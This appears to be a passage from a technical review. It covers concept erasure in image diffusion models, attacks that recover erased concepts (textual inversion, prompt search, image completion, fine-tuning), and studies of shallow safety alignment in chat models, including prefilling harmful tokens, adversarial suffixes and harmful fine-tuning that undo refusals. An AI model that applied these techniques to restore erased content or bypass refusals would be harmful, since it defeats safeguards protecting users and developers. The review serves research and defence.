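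To deal with the name itself, MACE trains a LoRA, a small low-rank addition to the weights, for each concept. The LoRA reduces the attention that the name receives in the part of the picture where the object appears. Training concentrates on the later denoising steps because the early ones produce only a vague outline that many people could share. This helps to erase Bill Clinton without damaging images of Bill Murray. A second closed-form solution then merges the LoRAs into one set of weights.

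Most of the erasure comes from the training. Lu and colleagues erased 100 celebrities and used a detector to test whether the model could still draw them. The celebrities were recognisable in 96.5% of the original model's pictures, 67.8% after the closed-form step alone, and 4.3% after the full method, MACE. Pictures of 100 other celebrities remained recognisable 84.6% of the time after MACE, compared with 93.9% originally. With 100 artists erased, MACE's FID was 12.71, compared with 77.72 for UCE on the same lists.

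RECE, which Gong and colleagues proposed, keeps the closed-form edit and applies it repeatedly. After UCE had erased nudity, the prompt "nudity" produced landscapes and other unrelated images. The researchers then solved for a text vector whose keys and values in the edited model were as close as possible to those of "nudity" in the original model. Given this vector, the edited model generated nude images again.

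Such a vector exists because $M$ is usually invertible when $\lambda$ is above zero, which means some input still produces exactly the concept's old keys and values. In the example with $\lambda=1$, the input $(10,-4)$ gives $(2,0)$. This input is more than five times as long as $c$, and ordinary words may never produce a vector like it. Still, its existence shows that the edit moved the concept elsewhere in the text space rather than deleting it.

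RECE adds the vector it finds to the list of concepts to erase, edits the matrices again and searches for another. Erasing these vectors without restriction badly damaged unrelated images, so the search penalises long vectors (erasing a vector of length zero would change nothing). On the I2P prompts, a detector counted 646 exposed body parts in the original model's images, 186 after UCE, 121 after ESD-u and 66 after RECE. After three rounds, the vectors RECE found no longer produced nude images. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the penalty steers the search away from long vectors, which might still produce nude images.

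SPACE addresses a different weakness. Closed-form methods work less well on SDXL, whose key and value matrices contain 340 million numbers, than on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where they contain 19 million. Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty Space*, suggest that the larger matrices spread a concept over many redundant weights, and that UCE responds with tiny changes everywhere. They add a penalty on the absolute size of every weight:

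$$\min_W\; L_{\text{UCE}}(W)+\lambda_s\sum_{a,b}|W_{ab}|$$

Here $L_{\text{UCE}}$ is the UCE loss and $\lambda_s$ sets the strength of the penalty. This has no closed-form solution, so SPACE solves it iteratively. Each iteration takes a step that lowers the UCE loss, then shrinks every weight towards zero and sets the smallest ones to exactly zero. On SDXL this removes 80 to 90% of the weights in the key and value matrices and cuts the storage they need by about 70%.

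On the SDXL version of the nudity test, 61 of the original model's images contained nudity, compared with 37 after UCE, 23 after RECE and 16 after SPACE. Sparsity seems to matter, because the same procedure without the sparsity penalty gave images much like UCE's. But Novello and Tonello chose the target and anchor wording separately for SPACE and UCE, which may explain some of the difference between those two methods.

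The style results are less convincing. After SPACE erased Van Gogh from SDXL, a classifier still matched 72% of the images to his style, compared with 86% after UCE. Picasso's style, which should have survived, fell from 100% to 58%, while UCE left it at 98%. SPACE penalizes the weights themselves, not the changes to them, so it deletes most of each matrix whether or not those weights relate to Van Gogh, which may partly explain these results. The edited matrix is also no longer $W_0$ multiplied by a fixed matrix, so the edit has no exact equivalent as a change to the text.

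### Reading and writing

To compare erasure with refusal removal, set the anchor in the one-concept formula to zero and let $\lambda$ tend to 0. With $\hat c$ for $c$ rescaled to length 1, the edit becomes

$$W=W_0(I-\hat c\hat c^\top)$$

Refusal removal is

$$W=(I-\hat r\hat r^\top)W_0$$

Both methods use the same kind of projection, but it multiplies the weight matrix on the right in UCE and on the left in refusal removal. The UCE version is a limiting case of the published formula, and its developers did not use it as an edit. Real edits have a non-zero anchor (even an empty prompt has text vectors), so they redirect the concept instead of only subtracting it.

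Expanding the products shows what each edit subtracts:

$$W_0-(W_0\hat c)\,\hat c^\top\qquad\text{and}\qquad W_0-\hat r\,(W_0^\top\hat r)^\top$$

Both methods subtract a matrix of the form $uv^\top$ from a weight matrix, where $v$ determines which input direction the subtraction affects and $u$ determines which output direction it changes. Erasure sets $v$ so that the edited weight matrix no longer responds to the concept's direction, regardless of the output that direction used to produce. Refusal removal instead sets $u$ so that the output no longer has a component along the refusal direction, regardless of the input.

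When $\hat c=\hat r$, the two edits are the same for $W_0=I$ but can differ for other matrices. Suppose $W_0$ swaps the two coordinates and both directions are $(1,0)$. The unedited matrix turns the input $(3,5)$ into $(5,3)$. The input-side edit removes the 3 before the swap and gives $(5,0)$, while the output-side edit removes the 5 after the swap and gives $(0,3)$. The output can still have a component along the first axis after the input-side edit, because the swap moves the second input coordinate there. The output-side edit removes that component for every input.

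This makes the refusal edit more complete in one respect. It covers every matrix that writes to the residual stream, so no prompt can give the stream a component along $\hat r$. UCE's edit targets particular text vectors, so another vector can still produce the erased concept's original keys and values. But the refusal edit only guarantees the removal of one direction, and refusal can also depend on others.

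Erasure does not have to act on the input side. Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*, proposed CASE, which takes its directions from activations, as refusal removal does. The method runs the model on prompts for the concept, records the output of each cross-attention layer at every denoising step, and finds the main directions in those outputs. It does the same for concepts to keep. With $P_F$ as the projection onto the directions to forget and $P_R$ as the projection onto those to retain, the edit is

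$$W=\big(I-P_F(I-P_R)\big)W_0$$

Moon and colleagues specified no concepts to preserve when they erased nudity, so $P_R=0$ and the edit was $(I-P_F)W_0$. This is the refusal formula with several directions instead of one. A cross-attention layer outputs a weighted average of value vectors, so removing these directions from the value matrix keeps them out of the layer's output for any prompt.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, CASE lowered the share of images with detected nudity from 37.7% to 1.6%, while UCE lowered it to 19.6%. CASE also did more damage to related concepts that should have survived, lowering a score for them from 60.9% to 40.2%, while UCE lowered it to 57.1%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of which side of the matrix each method acts on, because CASE also removed several directions and estimated them from 50 prompts.

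The same paper describes CURE, an earlier method that uses no anchor and removes a subspace of text vectors from the key and value matrices. CURE is closer than UCE to the pure input-side projection. With CURE, 26.3% of images still had detected nudity.

### What happens to other wordings

The pure projection removes a concept completely only from vectors that point exactly along $c$. In the example, a related text vector $(1.2,1.6)$, perhaps from a paraphrase, has length 2 and a cosine similarity of 0.6 to $c$. The projection changes it to $(0,1.6)$, which is 80% of its original length. In general, a vector with cosine similarity $k$ keeps a fraction $\sqrt{1-k^2}$ of its length, so even one with a similarity of 0.9 keeps 44%. Adding the anchor back (with $\lambda$ still tending to 0) gives $(0,2.2)$, which is the surviving 1.6 plus 0.6 from the anchor.

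If the surviving part carries some of the artist's style, a differently worded prompt can still produce that style, but nothing of the artist is left if it represents only that the picture is a painting. The same arithmetic applies to refusal. Ablating one refusal direction leaves a second, orthogonal direction at full length, and it leaves 80% of the length of a direction whose cosine similarity to the first is 0.6. Going by this example, both edits should work best on cases close to the ones used to compute them.

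Tests with synonyms partly support the prediction. Lu and colleagues used UCE to erase ten everyday object classes, one at a time, then prompted each edited model with the class name and three synonyms. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the object.

| Erased class | Name, original model | Name, after UCE | Synonyms, original model | Synonyms, after UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 95.8% | 4.7% | 75.9% | 37.3% |
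| Airplane | 96.1% | 40.3% | 95.1% | 49.8% |
| Cat | 98.9% | 2.4% | 99.1% | 2.6% |
| Average of ten classes | 98.6% | 13.5% | 83.6% | 23.2% |

On average, erasing a class's name also erased most of the effect of its synonyms. About 14% of the original recognition remained for the names and 28% for the synonyms, but this varied widely by class. Synonyms for "automobile" kept about half of their effect, while those for "cat" kept almost none, perhaps because the text vectors of the "cat" synonyms lie closer to the one UCE edited.

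A word can also fail to cover a whole concept. Gong and colleagues found that when they prompted the original Stable Diffusion with "nudity", almost all the images showed women. In their I2P test, erasing that word with UCE reduced the count of exposed female body parts by 82% and male ones by 52%.

Moon and colleagues tested more directly how well text vectors generalise. They used six prompts for a concept to build two sets of directions, one from text vectors and one from cross-attention activations. They then trained a simple classifier on each set and tested both classifiers on new, more natural prompts for the same concept. Averaged over styles, fictional characters and celebrities, the activation-based classifier recognised about five times as many of these prompts as the text-based one. Some of this advantage may come from the larger amount of data, since each prompt yields a different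 activation for every starting noise and denoising step.

Refusal removal has a similar advantage over UCE, because its direction is an average over many instructions. UCE is fast largely because it needs no images and never has to run the image generator, but it can work from a single name, and then nothing averages out the effect of the particular wording.

| Edit | What it targets | Where it acts | Data it needs | What it leaves untouched |
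|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal removal | A direction measured in the residual stream | Output side of every matrix that writes to the residual stream | 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, plus 32 of each to choose the direction; no sample answers | Everything at right angles to the direction, including any other refusal directions there |
| UCE | The text vector of a concept's name, which it redirects to an anchor | Input side of the key and value matrices, about 2% of the U-Net's weights | Names of the concepts to erase, their anchors and the concepts to preserve; no images | The text encoder and the layers that form the picture |
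| CASE | Several directions in the output of each cross-attention layer | Output side of the same matrices | Prompts for the concept and usually for concepts to keep, which the model has to run | The text encoder, the rest of the U-Net and the directions it retains |

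## Recovering concepts after erasure

Ordinary prompts cannot show whether a concept has been removed or only suppressed, so researchers have tried to recover erased concepts with unusual inputs, half-finished pictures, extra noise and further training. The results are hard to interpret because these probes can supply part of the concept. For example, a model given most of a picture of a church may complete it even if it has retained little about churches. A recovery is therefore stronger evidence that the model retained the concept when the probe supplies less of it.

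### Searching for another input

*Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Five of them change the model's weights: ESD, UCE, Concept Ablation, Selective Amnesia and Forget-Me-Not. The other two, negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion, steer the model away from a concept while it generates an image. The researchers suspected that all seven worked like input filters, blocking a concept's name and similar prompts while other inputs could still produce it.

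To look for such inputs, they used textual inversion, a technique that other researchers had designed for adding a user's own objects or people to an image generator. It gives the model a new word and adjusts that word's vector $v$ until the model predicts the noise in a few pictures of the concept as accurately as possible:

$$v^* = \arg\min_v\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c(v))\|_2^2\,\right]$$

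Here $c(v)$ is the text embedding of a prompt that contains the new word. This is the ordinary training loss, but the weights stay fixed and only $v$ changes. The researchers had to adapt the loss for the two steering methods. The table shows averages over all seven methods.

| Concepts | Measure | Prompt with the concept's name | After textual inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds of object | Images in which a classifier recognised the object | 9.9% | 57.9% |
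| Two celebrities | Images in which a detector recognised the person | 8.2% | 67.1% |
| Art styles | Viewers' confidence that the style matched, from 1 to 5 | 1.31 | 3.7 |
| Nudity | Exposed body parts detected in 4,703 images | 26.2 | 170.9 |

The steering methods raise the averages because they let more of the erased objects through even before the search. For the five weight edits, recognition of objects rose from 3.5% before the search to 50.0% after it, compared with 77.9% for the unedited model. Results also varied by object. After Forget-Me-Not, textual inversion recovered parachutes in 93.4% of images but never recovered a church. Pham and colleagues write that their search could fully circumvent all seven methods, which is more than these figures support. They attribute the few failures partly to general damage to the models, since some models that resisted the search also drew unrelated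 things badly.

Some recoveries went beyond the unedited model, which produced only 99.75 detected body parts on the same prompts. Viewers also found the unedited model's imitations of the artists less convincing than the recovered ones. The learned vector evidently does more than undo an edit. It adds the concept to prompts that may not include it, and it is derived from real examples of the artist's work.

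The researchers also put vectors learned on edited models into the unedited model, where they again produced the erased style. This supports the filtering explanation, because it suggests that the vectors were alternative routes to the concept that existed before the edit and that the edit had not blocked.

### Avoidance and destruction

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* tests whether an erased concept can return and also compares how different methods make it disappear. Lu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of edit. Guidance-based avoidance interferes with the prompt's guidance, as ESD does, and they expect it to leave the model able to draw the concept. Destruction-based removal makes the concept itself improbable, as gradient ascent does.

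They tested seven methods on ten kinds of object, such as churches and parachutes, and on the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. The methods included the weight edits described in earlier sections and STEREO, which trains a model against prompts that bring the erased concept back.

The probes changed different parts of the generation process:

- Two probes changed the text input. One was textual inversion, and the other, UnlearnDiffAtk, searched automatically for prompts that made the edited model draw the concept.
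- Two supplied visual context. For inpainting, the edited model filled in the missing centre of a picture of the concept. For completion, it finished a picture that the unedited model had begun, taking over after 5 or 10 of the 50 denoising steps.
- One added extra random noise after every denoising step, which let the picture stray further from its usual course.

The table shows the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column shows how often it recognised other concepts that the model should still be able to draw.

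| Method | Name only | Textual inversion | Prompt search | Completion from step 5 | Completion from step 10 | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
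| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

The erasure methods are almost indistinguishable when prompted with the concept's name alone, but textual inversion separates them sharply. UCE, ESD-x and RECE look like avoidance, while gradient ascent and the task vector look more like destruction. ESD-u falls between the two, though Lu and colleagues classify it as avoidance.

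Models that resisted one probe did not always resist the others. RECE, which looks for text vectors that revive a concept and erases those too, withstood the prompt search much better than UCE did, but textual inversion only somewhat better. STEREO withstood both text searches, but the concept returned in 21.2% of images when the model took over at step 10. Gradient ascent models almost never drew the concept after textual inversion, but the prompt search recovered it in 6.5% of images. In one case, extra noise brought back a church after both text searches had failed on the same model. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no input would bring the concept back.

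The erasure methods that best resisted recovery also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. This makes it harder to conclude that they removed the erased concept, because a badly damaged model might fail a probe even if it had retained the concept. But gradient ascent must have affected the erased concept in particular. Models edited this way still drew unrelated concepts recognisably about half the time, so if general damage were the only obstacle, textual inversion should have recovered far more than 0.6%.

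The researchers also gradually strengthened each edit and tracked how the pictures changed. With gradient ascent and the task vector, the pictures moved steadily away from the original concept, while with ESD they moved away at first and then levelled off near what the model produces without a prompt. This fits the distinction between destruction and avoidance, but the researchers say the boundary isn't absolute, and the behaviour of STEREO and the task vector varied with the probe.

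### How much the probe contributes

Recovering an erased concept through textual inversion may not show that the model retained it, because the method was originally designed to introduce things a model had not been trained on. A model trained without images of a particular breed of dog may still be able to generate that breed by combining features it learned from other dogs, if one vector can describe the right combination. Recovery could then show only that the model retained the features that make up the concept.

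Pham and colleagues ran two controls to test this objection. The first used four film characters. Sonic and Miles Morales appeared many times in a search of LAION-5B, a large collection of captioned pictures from the web, while Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099 appeared rarely or not at all. Textual inversion worked much worse for the two rare characters. For the second control, they trained two small diffusion models on handwritten digits, one with all ten digits and one without zeros. Textual inversion was worse at producing a zero in the model trained without them.

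These controls are evidence against the idea that textual inversion can create any concept from nothing. But they are example pictures without measured success rates, so they cannot show how much of UCE's 71.2% would remain in a model that had never learned the concepts. They also do not include the direct comparison, which would be Stable Diffusion retrained without churches or parachutes.

Comparing erasure methods is a partial substitute. Lu and colleagues applied the same search to every edited model, and the results ranged from 0.6% to 71.2%, so the example pictures alone cannot have been enough. But gradient ascent trains a model to get a concept wrong. A model that had never seen churches might do better under the probe, so the score for gradient ascent is not a reliable baseline for a model that never learned the concept.

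Inpainting gives the weakest evidence of the five probes. The mask covered 225 by 225 pixels of a 512 by 512 picture, about 19% of its area, but the classifier was applied to the whole picture. It detected the concept in 61.7 to 69.1% of the completed pictures across the seven methods, compared with 77.7% for the unedited model. Even gradient ascent scored 61.7%, presumably because most of the object was still visible around the patch.

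The researchers also used CLIP to measure how well the filled-in patch alone matched the concept's name. The unedited model scored 29.5, and the edited models ranged from 22.7 for STEREO to 26.9 for UCE. By this measure ESD-u (23.9) left less of the concept than gradient ascent (24.8) or the task vector (25.9), which reverses their order under textual inversion. The task-vector model could still fill in a recognisable part of *The Starry Night*, although text searches had recovered little from that model.

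Completing half-finished pictures, a test that *Unlearning or Concealment?* (Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues, 2024) used before Lu and colleagues adopted it, has a similar problem. The unedited model produces the early layout, so the edited model may only have to add detail to something that already resembles a church. Consistent with this, every method scored higher when the edited model took over at step 10 instead of step 5. The half-finished picture was not sufficient by itself, though, because the models edited with gradient ascent turned most of these pictures into something else. As with textual inversion, measuring how much of UCE's 62.1% reflects retained ability would require a comparison with a model that had never learned the concept.

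Extra noise contributes the least, because random numbers contain no picture of a church. The main concern is selection, because the researchers generated 24 images per prompt at different noise levels and used CLIP to keep the one closest to the concept. If a model had only a 1% chance of drawing the concept each time, at least one of 24 independent attempts would succeed 21% of the time. The scores in the table therefore overstate how readily the concept returns. However, selection cannot add a church to an image, so a recognisable church must have come from the model.

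Much of the recovery occurred without unusual noise. With a standard sampler that adds some randomness at each step, the classifier recognised the erased concept in 13.0% of images for ESD-u, 16.9% for UCE and 20.4% for ESD-x, compared with close to zero with the usual deterministic sampler. Part of the apparent erasure therefore depended on how the researchers generated the test images. Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that noise can bring a concept back, but the proof assumes that the edited model retains some trace of the concept, so it is not evidence that a trace exists.

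### Starting noise that reproduces a picture

A particular starting noise may also lead an edited model to an erased concept. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) searched for such noise by running generation in reverse from a picture of the concept. This gave them an estimate of the starting noise from which the edited model would reproduce the picture. They reasoned that if the model had forgotten the concept, the copy should be poor or the noise should be very unlike randomly sampled noise.

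Across nine erasure methods and six concepts, the edited models closely reproduced pictures of the erased concepts. For churches, the copies from the ESD model had an average similarity to the originals of 28.76 decibels (higher is closer), and a classifier recognised a church in 96% of them. A second measure divides the starting noise's distance from typical random noise by the same distance for everyday photographs. A ratio of 1 means that the erased concept is no more unusual than the photographs, and a high ratio would suggest successful erasure. The ESD model's ratio was 2.00.

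The unedited model's results for churches were almost identical, with a quality of 28.71 decibels, 96% recognised and a ratio of 2.06. Rusanovsky and colleagues take such similarities as evidence that erasure had not made the models forget. But the results would also be similar if the test barely depended on what a model has learned about churches. Stable Diffusion's starting noise consists of 16,384 numbers, and the method calculates them from the picture that the model then has to reproduce. The noise may already contain most of the information in the picture, so that the model needs to do little more than general denoising.

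The researchers tested whether their method was so powerful that it could reproduce any image. They cut a picture of a church into small squares, shuffled them and tried to reproduce the result with a model that had erased churches. The quality was about 15 decibels, compared with 26.3 for the intact picture, and the noise was less typical. The method therefore cannot reproduce every image equally well. But a shuffled picture is unlike anything the model saw in training, so it is a poor substitute for a natural picture of an unfamiliar object. A better control would use a model that had learned to draw ordinary scenes but had never seen a church.

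In another experiment, they began the search from unrelated photographs and found at least ten clearly different starting noises for each of several pictures. They suggest that fully erasing a concept may be intractable, since an edit would have to redirect all of these starting points. That conclusion depends on counting a model as remembering any image it can reproduce from suitable noise, which could include images of things it had never seen.

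### Concepts that return after later training

Ordinary fine-tuning can undo erasure even when nobody is trying to recover the concept. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues call this concept resurgence in *Unstable Unlearning* (2024). They erased concepts from Stable Diffusion with seven methods, then fine-tuned the models on other concepts of the same kind. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, they trained on pictures of other celebrities. The table shows how often the erased concepts appeared in Stable Diffusion 1.4 for four of the methods, including EraseDiff, which fine-tunes the model with two linked objectives.

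| Method | Celebrities, before fine-tuning | Celebrities, after | Objects, before fine-tuning | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

Resurgence depended on the type of concept. Iron Man returned in only 10% of images after ESD and 37% after EraseDiff. For ESD, resurgence also increased with the number of concepts erased together. Erased objects sometimes appeared unprompted. After fine-tuning, for example, one model with cars erased generated a car when prompted for an airplane.

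Resurgence can be strong evidence that a model retained something of an erased concept, because the new training pictures do not include that concept. For example, portraits of other celebrities cannot teach a model what Andrew Garfield looks like. If a face detector identifies him in the model's images again after fine-tuning, the details of his face must already have been in the model. The evidence is weaker for objects, because a photograph of one object often has others in the background, and the erased one may be among them.

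The theory that Suriyakumar and colleagues offer does not itself imply retention. They analyse a simplified linear model that predicts the noise in $x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$ as $Wx_t$. Let $P_C$ be the projection onto the concept's directions. They assume that erasure succeeded completely, which means $P_CW=0$. Differentiating the squared error with respect to $W$ and projecting the result onto those directions gives

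$$P_C\nabla_W L_t = 2P_C\big(W\,\mathbb{E}[x_tx_t^\top]-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,I\big) = -2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,P_C$$

This gradient is not zero, so further training immediately starts to change the weights along the erased directions, even though erasure had reduced them to zero. The researchers say the concept will inevitably return when the new data overlap with it. Under their assumptions, however, the gradient does not depend on the data, because the added noise has a component in every direction and the model must learn to predict it. The linear model shows that weights along erased directions can become nonzero again, but not how a particular person's face could reappear.

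In the tests by Lu and colleagues, UCE was the easiest weight edit to get round with textual inversion, yet it barely changed under later fine-tuning. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that UCE is robust to fine-tuning because it maps a name directly to a broader concept. Training on other people's portraits does little to reconnect an erased name with the old face, whereas textual inversion optimizes a new input to produce that face. UCE's stability is useful to a developer who worries about restoring a concept by accident, but it does not show that UCE removed more than ESD did.

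George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, also found that erased concepts returned after fine-tuning, even with general or unrelated prompts. They trained the edited models on ten further concepts in sequence. The erased concepts included golf balls, Van Gogh's style, celebrities and sexual content.

A related effect occurs in image classifiers. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made classifiers forget particular training examples, which reduced accuracy on those examples to around 50%. Fine-tuning only on the remaining examples raised accuracy on the forgotten ones to nearly 100%. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* offers the explanation that many unlearning methods appear to succeed mainly because the last layer's features no longer line up with the part of the classifier that assigns labels. Realigning them could restore the old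 behaviour without relearning the features, though image generators may not work the same way.

Later training can also be designed to restore a concept. In *LURE*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned edited models on a few pictures of each erased concept, with a penalty that kept the concepts from interfering with one another. They erased four objects together from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then restored all four at once. Average recognition of the objects rose from almost zero to 97% in the model erased with UCE and to 87% in the one erased with RECE. With SPEED, an erasure method that only allows changes that leave retained concepts alone, it rose from 11% to 99%.

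These figures show strong recovery, but they are weak evidence that the model had retained the erased concepts, because the method trains it on pictures of them. The experiments did not include a comparison with a model that had never learned the concepts. The method also checks images during generation and accepts only those that a separate classifier assigns to the intended concept. In a test with three erased objects, leaving out this check lowered recognition of tench, a kind of fish, from 69.6% to 36.2%, and recognition of parachutes from 95.8% to 78.2%. Plain fine-tuning on all three objects together worked much less well, recovering tench in only 13.2% of images, so training on examples was not always enough to restore a concept.

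### Identifying what a developer erased

All these experiments start with a known concept. In *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether someone could compare a model's original and edited weights to work out which concepts a developer had erased. Their method, TRACER, does this without generating any images.

UCE's one-concept formula shows why this is possible. The edit adds $\Delta W = W_0(c^*-c)c^\top/(\lambda+\|c\|^2)$ to each key and value matrix. Multiplying the change by its own transpose gives

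$$\Delta W^\top\Delta W = \frac{\|W_0(c^*-c)\|^2}{(\lambda+\|c\|^2)^2}\;cc^\top$$

The only direction in this matrix is that of $c$, the text vector of the erased concept. In the earlier numerical example, with $c=(2,0)$, the product has 0.8 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so it points along the first axis, as $c$ does. TRACER computes these products for all the weights that changed, combines them, and searches for the words whose vectors best account for the result. It adds words one at a time and stops when the remaining candidates no longer stand out.

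Deng and colleagues tested TRACER on Stable Diffusion 1.5 models edited with 12 erasure methods, and counted a result as correct only if it included every erased concept and no others. TRACER was correct for 94 to 100% of the edited models, depending on the method and the number of concepts erased. For UCE it was correct every time, even with 20 concepts erased together. Comparing images from before and after the edit worked much less well. When UCE had erased five concepts, the comparison found only 36.6% of them, even though the researchers supplied the number of concepts, while TRACER found them all. Erasure also alters images of neighbouring concepts, which makes the erased ones hard to identify from images alone.

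The method needs the original weights and a list of candidate words that includes the erased concepts. Its success shows that an edit leaves a readable trace, but doesn't show that the edited model can still generate the concept. TRACER also identified every concept erased by STEREO, which had resisted most attempts at recovery. The trace matters for privacy either way. If a developer erases people who asked not to appear in generated images and then releases the edited weights of a public model, anyone who compares the two versions may be able to identify those people.

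## How much of a language model safety training changes

Comparing an image generator's weights before and after an edit can reveal which concept a developer erased. Researchers have similarly compared chat models with versions that had less safety training to find out how much that training changes. They often describe the change as shallow, but they use the word in several senses. Safety training may change a model's output probabilities at only a few token positions, which researchers measure by comparing two models' predictions at each position. Refusal may depend on only a few weights, which they test by removing weights until the model stops refusing. Or training may change what a model does with a harmful request but leave it able to answer and to recognise the harm, which they test by reading and changing its activations. The change can be shallow in one of these senses without being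 shallow in the others.

### The first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested two chat models on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2 7B began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

They then began the corresponding base models' replies with refusal phrases and let the models continue. Without an opening, the Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. This fell to 14.4% when the reply began with "I apologize" and to 2.1% when it began with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the figures were 85.4%, 14.1% and 1.0%. In ordinary text, people who say they cannot help rarely go on to help, and a base model has learned that pattern. Safety training could therefore produce much of a chat model's refusal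 just by making the opening words likely.

To find out whether it does, the researchers took harmful answers to the same instructions and compared the two models' predictions at each position $k$, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_k=\sum_v p_k(v)\,\log\frac{p_k(v)}{q_k(v)}$$

Here $p_k(v)$ is the probability the chat model gives to token $v$ after the instruction and the first $k-1$ tokens of the harmful answer, and $q_k(v)$ is the base model's probability for the same token. The divergence is 0 when the two models give every token the same probability. Suppose a reply can begin only with "I" or "Sure". The base model gives each a probability of 0.5, while the chat model gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The divergence at the first position is $0.99\ln 1.98+0.01\ln 0.02\approx 0.64$. If both models make the same predictions after "Sure", the divergence at the second position is 0.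 This chat model would rarely start a harmful answer, but it would continue one just as the base model does.

The real models showed a similar pattern. In both Llama-2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. It implies that a model should fail to refuse if its reply gets past the opening without a refusal, and this often happened. Llama-2's reply was harmful in 42.1% of cases when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when they supplied 40.

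They trace the problem to the training data. People who write example replies do not start by helping with a crime and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores replies that the model generates, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal produces few harmful beginnings to learn from. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a theoretical explanation for supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. Under its theorem's assumptions, predictions at late positions in a reply stay close to the base model's, so the training signal remains concentrated on early positions.

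Fine-tuning can undo refusal by changing a model's predictions for the first few tokens of a reply. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 on 100 harmful requests with answers, and its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates. The model's predictions changed most at the start of the reply. They then added a penalty for moving away from the original predictions, applied most strongly to the first five tokens. After training on harmful examples with the penalty, the model gave harmful replies to 4.6% of requests, compared with 88.9% without it. This is better evidence than the divergence curve that the opening tokens matter, because the penalty directly limits changes to them. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) also constrains fine-tuning, but selects tokens by identity instead of position. It ranks the vocabulary by how much each token's probability differs between an aligned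 model and its base model on harmful questions, and uses the top 50.

### Training a model to change course

If shallowness comes from the training examples, different examples should reduce it. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows. They trained Llama-2 7B on these and, to preserve its other behaviour, on ordinary requests paired with the model's own answers. The table shows how often three kinds of attack produced harmful replies.

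| Test | Original model | After the new training |
|---|---|---|
| Reply begins with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Reply begins with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Adversarial suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The divergence from the base model also rose at later positions, so the training did extend the change further into the reply. General quality fell only slightly, with the win rate against an older OpenAI model dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training also reduced the success of the attacks based on sampling and suffixes, even though these placed no harmful text in the reply, which supports the idea that they had exploited the same weakness. Suffixes still worked nearly a fifth of the time, and fine-tuning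 on harmful examples could still undo refusal.

The benefit is also limited when the harmful text is much longer. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested a Gemma 2 9B model trained in this way on replies that already contained 500 tokens of a harmful answer. The model refused to continue in 47 to 61% of cases, depending on the benchmark, while the ordinary version refused in at most 1.3%.

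### A safety signal late in a reply

When a model continues a harmful answer, its activations may still indicate that the answer is harmful. Zhang and colleagues tested this by inserting the chat template's markers for the start of the assistant's turn into a half-finished reply and recording the activations there. Linear classifiers trained on these activations distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy in models from several families, while classifiers that used the last token of the reply itself did worse. In tests with longer replies, the signal remained usable after 2,500 tokens.

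A classifier can find information that a model never uses, so this result alone doesn't show that the models could act on the signal. But inserting the markers also changed the models' behavior. Claude Sonnet 4 refused in fewer than 25% of cases after 100 tokens of a harmful answer. With the markers inserted, it refused in over 95%, even after 500 tokens. A distilled DeepSeek model recovered less well, although a classifier could still detect the signal in its activations almost perfectly.

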